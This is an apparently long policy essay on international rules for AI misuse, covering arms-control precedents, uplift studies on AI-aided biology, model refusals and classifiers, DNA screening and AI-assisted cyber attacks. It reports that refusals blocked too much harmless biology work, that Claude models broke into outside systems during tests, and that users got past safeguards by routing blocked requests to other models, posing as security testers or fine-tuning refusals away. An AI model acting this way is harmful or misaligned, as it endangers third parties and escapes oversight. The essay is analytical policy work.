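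New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

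Those six months have passed without a new treaty. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement laid out no steps towards limits. Putin said that it would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A bigger obstacle than fear of inspectors is that China has little reason to accept a ceiling while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, the figures in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

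NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states do not give up weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports the first claim, but the INF Treaty counts against it, since the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of modern missiles. A treaty can also be worth having even if it does not last for ever. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, including some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

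### How far the record applies to AI

A list of signed treaties leaves out failed negotiations, such as those over air forces in the 1920s, so it is weak evidence of how likely an AI treaty is. This matters less for the claim examined here, which is about what states should accept, because one treaty that was plainly worth having is enough of a precedent. The Montreal Protocol is one such treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is very probably another.

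A more troublesome bias in the list is that states may have given up mostly what they valued least. Many generals doubted that germ weapons would ever be useful, few armies were counting on blinding lasers, and CFCs had substitutes. Obedient AI looks more like the aircraft of the 1920s, which every government wanted for both its economy and its defence. So the record is good evidence for narrow rules against uses that hardly any state wants to protect, but much weaker evidence for limits on the AI that governments plan to rely on.

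*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. This complicates treaties but doesn't rule them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets factories handle toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes, and sends inspectors to check. The Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar exception but has no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet agency Biopreparat to develop weapons under civilian cover. AI is a harder case than chemistry because the same model can write both hospital software and attack code, with no change in the building for an inspector to see.

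Software is also harder to count than ships. Coe and Vaynman themselves expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to distinguish from anything civilian. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show what harm an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead the field and that it may move faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and in the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, in which states tell each other more about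 their military AI without accepting limits.

Like McBride and Thierer's doubts about inspection, these objections apply more to models than to data centres. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors can monitor the production of fissile material far more easily than the final assembly of a nuclear weapon, because production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while a small team could disguise assembly on any military base. Training the most capable AI systems is like producing fissile material, and misusing a finished model is like assembling the weapon. But a data centre may process a company's trade secrets and an army's war plans on the same chips, so an inspector who could see everything would be unwelcome, as a French inspector would have been in Britain's empty arsenals. A treaty on training would need a tool similar to the sensor at the missile factory, able to detect a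 forbidden training run without revealing anything about the permitted work beside it.

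## Biological weapons and AI that helps whoever asks

Hardly any government wants private groups to be able to start an epidemic, so biological weapons are a good place to look for a binding rule on AI that many states would accept. The argument for one has four steps:

1. Capable AI makes it easier for people who want to cause an epidemic to do so.
2. An obedient system gives this help to whoever asks.
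3. Epidemics cross borders, and a plotter needs only one country where the help is easy to get.
4. So states need common, binding limits on access to it.

Critics accept that epidemics cross borders. Some dispute the first two steps of the argument, while others accept both but think that limits on AI are the wrong remedy.

A few people want mass death. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligent system to design and help release a deadly virus. He bases the example on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult killed people with nerve gas, but its attempts with germs apparently killed nobody. Step 1 amounts to the claim that AI could supply what the cult still lacked despite having money, time and trained scientists.

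### Measuring uplift

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much AI increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools allow. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have bought the textbook.

The simplest way to look for uplift is to give a model an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems virologists face in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A beginner might not be able to act on the model's answers.

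Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore gave the questions to people. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest, with either several AI models or the internet alone. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

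The novices gained nothing from AI on a long virology design task, where they scored 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. On many of the other tasks, the AI alone did better than the novices using it.

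The UK government's AI Security Institute got a similar result for planning. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that novices with AI were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

Turning a feasible plan into a virus still takes a lot of laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do that work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance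 on five tasks that used a harmless virus to imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant overall or on any single task, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, this one difference was significant. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

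Too few people finished for the trial to settle much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling, but it makes a tenfold effect very unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

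Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the AI often gave wrong advice, which explains part of the result. Some people had taken the result as proof of the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the chat records and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a planning step that needed no manual skill. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had got this step right, and only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41 per cent.

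Those 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would not raise everyone else to the same rate. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Finding out how much difference that makes would take a new trial with current models.

The need for practical skill may be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Machines may also take over some of the handwork. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build and stock the laboratory and intervene when equipment failed, and its designers did not test whether a novice could use it to do anything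 dangerous.

### What a developer reports about its newest models

Novices may be the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and people with laboratory experience are better able to spot a model's errors and ask the right follow-up questions. Most of the evidence on such people comes from the AI companies, which publish safety tests in a "system card" when they release a model.

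Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold and short of the higher one, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 the same way, again "with some uncertainty".

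In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the human tests behind the September verdict may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic is also judging its own product.

The combined evidence makes step 1 likely for people with some training. For complete beginners, the uplift was probably modest in 2025, and nobody knows how large it is now. But even modest uplift can matter a lot when the harm is an epidemic. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people is one in a thousand without AI. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the expected toll would rise by 4,000 deaths a year. The true baseline might be far lower, and researchers know least about this number even though it matters most.

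### Models that refuse

An optimist about alignment can object to step 2 by arguing that a value-aligned model would refuse to help the cultist. Developers already train their models to refuse such requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges.

These measures do have some effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve who spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments. Classifiers on the company's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that those weaker models gave mainly clerical help.

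In another case from the same publication, a platform was reselling access to Claude to virologists, some of them at military institutes, in regions where Anthropic does not operate. When Claude blocked requests about making a virus more dangerous, the platform's developer wrote software to send such requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), warned that the cases cannot establish a link to any weapons programme. They are still good evidence that people refused by one company will look for another.

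Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, are a harder problem because their developers cannot monitor or ban users, and a user can train the refusals away. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. The experiment showed that refusals were cheap to remove, but it had no comparison group using only the internet, so it did not measure how much help the model added. Developers can make safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted a good deal of retraining. However, it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and only a rule that applies to foreign developers can oblige them to filter their data.

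Theft is a further risk, because a stolen model comes without the company's classifiers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with built-in mechanisms that would let states check or enforce rules on how the chips are used. They acknowledge that an attacker might need to compromise only one such device to extract a powerful model.

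Nielsen adds that some open-source developers see any barrier to knowledge as a fault. So one developer's refusal to help with biological weapons makes an attack harder, but it doesn't protect anyone from developers that don't refuse.

Refusals can also stop harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much of it, though it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. Classifiers cannot sort some research into harmless and dangerous. In two of Anthropic's misuse cases, scientists were redesigning toxins, which might produce painkillers or poisons, and its classifiers let most of the work through by design. The company concluded that a classifier cannot determine a user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most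 advanced biological abilities is to vet the users. It now sells one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

A binding rule could require every developer to do something similar once a model crosses an agreed threshold. It might also be fairer than present practice, in which a company excludes whole countries. One expert told Gounder that the five cases could involve ordinary scientists seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get. An international vetting scheme could admit such scientists openly.

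### Guarding the DNA instead of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should focus mainly on the later stages, where an attacker has to act in the world, rather than on limiting models. A model often cannot tell a harmful request from an innocent one, they say, because the harm depends on what the user does afterwards. They also consider nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability out of more hands, to be brittle. More developers would have to comply as training gets cheaper, a single leak could defeat the policy, and enforcing it would concentrate AI in a few companies. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society so that misuse does less damage and recovery is faster.

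DNA synthesis is the obvious place for such a defence in biology. Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order, and a company can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works just as well whether an attacker used an obedient model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Better ventilation, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines also protect people against natural epidemics, so they are worth paying for even if no attack ever comes.

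This is a good argument for doing these things first, but a less convincing one for doing nothing about models. The first Covid-19 vaccine was approved extraordinarily fast, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's sequence, but by then the disease had killed more than a million people. Screening is also unreliable. In 2024 Esvelt's group reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled its test orders for pieces of a pandemic virus. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that toxins redesigned with AI often got past screening software, and that improved software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Nielsen calls institutional controls of this kind the best sceptical response to his scenario, but doubts that institutions could adapt in time if AI capabilities jumped suddenly.

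*No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) summarises a policy analysis that sets out nine layers of defence and recommends using them together. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which others have to deter. If each layer fails independently, adding a mediocre one still helps. Screening that stops 90 per cent of attempts and model safeguards that stop half would together let through 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for screening alone. The real gain is smaller, because a plotter clever enough to get round one layer is more likely to get round the next.

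Physical controls need international law too. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that screens can lose customers to one that doesn't, and a plotter can order from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening therefore leaves out the suppliers who matter most. People who prefer physical controls, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, still have a reason to want a binding international rule, whether or not AI is hard to align.

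Someone who thinks only pessimism about alignment justifies binding rules on AI could fairly reply that a treaty on DNA synthesis regulates DNA, not AI. If the treaty removed almost all the danger, there would be little reason to regulate AI as well, however much it helped people make biological weapons. The case for binding limits on models therefore depends on how much danger remains once physical controls are in place. Those controls are currently patchy, and the remaining danger is considerable.

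### What the law covers in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention was written long before people could ask AI for help with a virus, and it does not mention software. Its main prohibition still covers a germ designed by AI, because it applies to biological agents whatever their origin or method of production. Article III forbids parties to assist any state, group of states or international organisation in making such weapons. A government that knowingly lent its AI to a foreign weapons programme would violate Article III, but the article's wording on assistance does not mention private individuals or groups.

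Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention applies more directly to individuals like the cultist. It requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory. A state must therefore try to stop a resident who is building a weapon with AI, and Resolution 1540 requires it to outlaw assistance with one. Neither text makes clear whether a state must also require AI developers to test their models, vet their users or guard their weights against theft.

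The parties could settle it without a new treaty. They meet every few years to review the convention and have often recorded common understandings of what its articles require. The next review is due by 2027. A new understanding would carry weight in interpreting a duty that already binds them, but it would need consensus, and the convention still has no inspectors to check compliance. Although the US government rejects global rules on AI itself, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

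Laws on AI models are uneven across jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes biological weapons among those risks. The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, noted in September 2026 that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks.

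Rules on gene synthesis are no further along, and no treaty specifically requires suppliers to screen orders. In 2024 the American government told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, but other buyers could still use suppliers that don't. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, and in September 2026 Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law in December 2025.

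A treaty duty to screen orders would be fairly easy to check, because a foreign government could place harmless test orders and see which suppliers flagged them. A duty on AI developers would also be easier to check than one might expect. A government could buy access to a model on the market, or download it, and test whether it helps with biological weapons, without an intrusive inspection of the company's weights and training methods. This would miss models that a state keeps secret, but a cultist could not rent those. Open-weight models must be tested before release, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

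## Cyber attack and the case for rules between states

A treaty on cyber attack would have to restrain the governments that sign it, unlike a treaty against germ terrorism, which mostly restrains other people. Hardly any government wants a cult to start an epidemic, but many want to be able to break into foreign computers, and some are very good at it. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked computers in British hospitals. It used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. A month later Russian military intelligence released another worm, NotPetya, through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to shipping and drug companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

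Two further differences weaken the case for a rule. An AI system that can find a flaw in a program can usually help to fix it, so limits on that skill would hinder defenders too. Cyber attacks also happen every day, and most victims recover. A hospital can restore its records from backups, and a power company can restore electricity. This strengthens the argument for waiting and correcting harms afterwards. But some harms can't be undone, such as the death of a patient because the ambulance had to drive to another town, or the exposure of a stolen secret.

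The case for binding rules between states needs five premises:

1. Obedient AI makes serious cyber attacks faster and cheaper.
2. Defenders who use the same AI will not catch up soon enough.
3. The attacks cross borders, and governments launch or shelter many of them, so no state can stop them with its own criminal law.
4. Voluntary promises fail, because each government gains by attacking while the others hold back.
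5. Other states could detect breaches of at least some binding rules, and those rules would do more good than harm.

WannaCry and NotPetya are enough to establish the third premise. The other four are less certain.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It instead offered the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure software that much of the world depends on (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill with code, which lets it both find flaws and fix them. A developer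 would therefore struggle to remove the dangerous skill while keeping the useful one.

Anthropic was describing its own product, but outsiders could follow a similar case in October. It concerned PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that in 2024 a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody found a way to turn this into an attack, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit with the help of AI, and twelve days later one of its researchers reported an attack that let a stranger run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Calif's staff are experts, so the case doesn't show what a beginner could do, but they took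 less than two weeks to find an attack that people had failed to find for two years.

The maintainers fixed this flaw and a related one on 21 October, a day after someone leaked information about them. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the fix, and millions soon afterwards. Few of these attacks succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that over 22.6 million systems were potentially affected, but that attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular publishing software. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives much of the credit to a secret effort to get fixes to the biggest web hosts first. He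 also thinks defenders were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

Hackers working for governments have begun to use AI to carry out attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

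The PHP flaws gave such groups another opening. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a report by the security firm Dream on a suspected Chinese group that combined the PHP attack with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the operation AI-assisted. The firewalls came from Palo Alto Networks (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*), one of the Glasswing partners. In a separate case, attackers took password data from a European government body, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs that they had used AI agents. Investigators in these later cases had to infer the use of AI from what the attackers left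 behind, whereas Anthropic could read the hackers' exchanges with Claude in 2025.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. These were some of the year's most alarming incidents, but they cannot count as evidence here because Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, and the argument here assumes aligned AI. The evidence for the first premise is still good without them, at least for skilled attackers.

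### The race to patch

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on timing. Suppose attackers need E days after a flaw becomes public to build a working attack, and an organisation needs P days to install the fix. The organisation is exposed for P − E days, or not at all if it patches first.

Suppose that, without AI, attackers need 30 days to exploit a vulnerability and the organisation needs 60 days to patch it, so it is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the organisation's to 20, the exposure falls to 19 days. But if the organisation still needs 45 days, the exposure rises to 44, although both sides have become faster. To keep the exposure to 30 days or less, the organisation has to patch within 31 days.

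In the PHP case, attackers needed no time. Poireault reports that Amazon logged an attempt on one of its decoy servers four days before the fix came out. Once E has fallen to zero, AI can't speed up attacks on published flaws any further, and every day it saves on patching helps defenders. But some organisations will never get that benefit. PHP's maintainers issue fixes only for version 8.2 and later, so anyone running an older version has to upgrade.

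Attackers can also get ahead by finding flaws before anyone publishes them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attacks on software flaws (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

Suppose attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any given flaw, independently of each other, and defenders fix everything they find. The chance that only the attackers find it is p(1 − p). In a program with 100 flaws, attackers can expect to find 9 that defenders miss when p is 10 per cent, 25 when p is 50 per cent, and 9 again when p is 90 per cent. If better AI raises p equally for both sides, that number therefore rises until p reaches 50 per cent and falls after that.

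The calculation is too favorable to defenders, because finding a flaw is starting to take much less work than fixing it. Between July and October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Whittaker notes that the number of reports keeps rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

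Even if defence wins in the end, it won't win everywhere at once. A large bank may become safer years before a provincial hospital does, and a successful attack on the hospital is more likely to kill someone. The second premise is therefore probably true for the next few years, and for longer in poorer places. Since defence may eventually win and a treaty might take ten years to negotiate, there is a reasonable case against an elaborate treaty.

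### When the flaw is in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they cannot be patched, and organisations have to replace the affected methods. The two companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. They now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, after earlier expecting the move to take several years.

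For encryption, the race to patch can begin before anyone has a working attack. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how to break the encryption. Switching to new encryption methods protects later messages but not the ones already recorded.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. There is a good case for some secrecy. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, says rumours about AI and encryption had spread alarm over the previous ten days, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the systems people use.

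Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that cryptography became strong because experts kept attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a treaty against using AI to study codes would be a mistake, because spies would continue the work after honest researchers had stopped.

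Her reasoning does support a common rule on disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and they mention no other government. Banks in Brazil and ministries in Kenya probably rely on much of the same cryptography. The NSA publicly urged a faster move to the new methods on 2 December, but its job also includes breaking foreign codes. There is no evidence that it has exploited these findings, but other countries cannot verify that it hasn't. Americans would be in the same position if a laboratory in China found the same weaknesses.

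### What states have already agreed

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Among other things, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let people use its territory for attacks, and it should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws. On 23 December that year the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. The same day, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

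This supports the premise that voluntary promises fail, but it is weaker evidence that a treaty would succeed, because Russia had already broken binding law by seizing Crimea the year before.

In July 2025 states agreed to turn the UN talks into a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Russia has long asked for a binding treaty on information security. The United States and most European governments have preferred voluntary norms on top of existing international law, partly because they suspect that Russia wants a legal basis for controlling what people say online.

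States have made more progress on crime. The Budapest Convention of 2001 has about eighty parties, including the United States but not Russia or China. It requires them to outlaw breaking into computers and to help one another collect evidence. A criminal who orders an AI system to break in commits the same offence as one who types the commands. The convention also covers people who supply hacking tools, but only if the tools are designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, so it doesn't cover a company that sells a general-purpose model.

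The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian proposal, could reach more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 70 states signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign in Hanoi. The convention takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and few states ratified it in the first months. Human rights groups object that it would help governments spy on their critics. Both conventions have the same gap on state attacks, since they rely on governments to prosecute the hackers, and a government won't prosecute officers for following its orders.

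### Rules that other states could check

A binding ban on attacking hospitals and power grids would require decent governments to give up very little in peacetime. Like the Geneva Protocol on gas, it would forbid using a weapon but not having it, so it would need no inspectors. The victims of an attack would know that someone had broken the ban, but they would also have to prove who. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues pointing to North Korea, and investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia. Obedient AI could make such forgeries easier by writing code in any group's style, although it could also help investigators compare far more evidence. A treaty might set up a panel of experts to examine the traces, so that other countries would not have to rely on the victim's spies.

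The ban would also have to deal with preparation for attacks. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. An intruder who is only looking around is hard to tell from one who is preparing to cut the power. The safest rule would forbid any intrusion into systems that run power grids or hospitals or control nuclear weapons, but the major powers may not want to give up such intrusions.

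As with DNA screening, a defender of the claim can reply that this ban does not regulate AI itself. This objection is weaker against controls on access to models. States could require developers to vet anyone who wants access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos, as Anthropic did with its Glasswing partners. Vetting would have made it harder for the hackers of 2025 to pose as a security company. As with biological misuse, a foreign government could check whether a company was complying by testing the models on sale.

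But nobody could test what a foreign spy agency runs on its own computers, so access controls would restrain criminals much more than governments. They would also burden legitimate users more than similar controls in biology would, because few people need help with dangerous viruses, while every hospital and power company needs help finding flaws in its own systems. All eleven organisations that Anthropic named as partners are based in the United States. An international rule would have to give vetted defenders elsewhere the same access, or it would leave them worse protected than they are now. This is one reason to put resilience ahead of nonproliferation here.

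A duty to disclose flaws would help defenders everywhere, but governments could easily evade it because inspectors cannot detect what an analyst has merely memorized. The NSA had known for years about the flaw behind WannaCry, and the public learned of this only because someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. AI may make governments less tempted to keep flaws secret, since a flaw is worth less to a spy agency if its rivals' models will soon find it too. The attempt on Amazon's decoy server may be an early example. Whittaker says the attacker had either stolen details of the flaw or found it independently.

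The duty would work better for AI developers. States could require them to report any serious flaw their models find to the people who maintain the software, within a fixed time. Auditors could compare the developers' records with the reports that maintainers received, and many employees would have to stay silent to hide a flaw. A treaty should send reports to the maintainers before any government. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and critics suspect that its intelligence services see those reports. Flaws in cryptography would need a different channel, because no single organisation maintains it. An international group of cryptographers could decide when to warn everyone.

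Compulsory reporting would also overwhelm small teams like PHP's with even more reports. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to replace CFCs, and a treaty on software flaws could likewise require the countries with the largest AI companies to pay for repairs.

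## Why one lax country can undo rules against misuse

Someone planning an attack can look abroad for DNA or for help from AI, so everyone's safety may depend on the country that does least to prevent misuse. This may be a strong reason for a treaty that includes every state, though some of the economics of such problems suggests that states might cooperate without one.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

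A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everybody contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries and X is the benefit they all share, then:

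- for aggregate effort, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- for a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- for a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods along the same lines. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions takes aggregate effort, because the climate responds to the world's total emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not contained it, the disease would have survived despite every other country's campaign. Deflecting an asteroid takes one best shot, and Barrett argues in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* that one country would find it worth doing alone.

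Preventing AI misuse involves several kinds of public good. One good vaccine, or one correct repair to a widely used program, can protect people everywhere, so research on defences depends largely on the best single effort. Reducing everyday online fraud depends on the combined efforts of all countries. But a pathogen released in any country endangers all the others, and Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the country that does the least.

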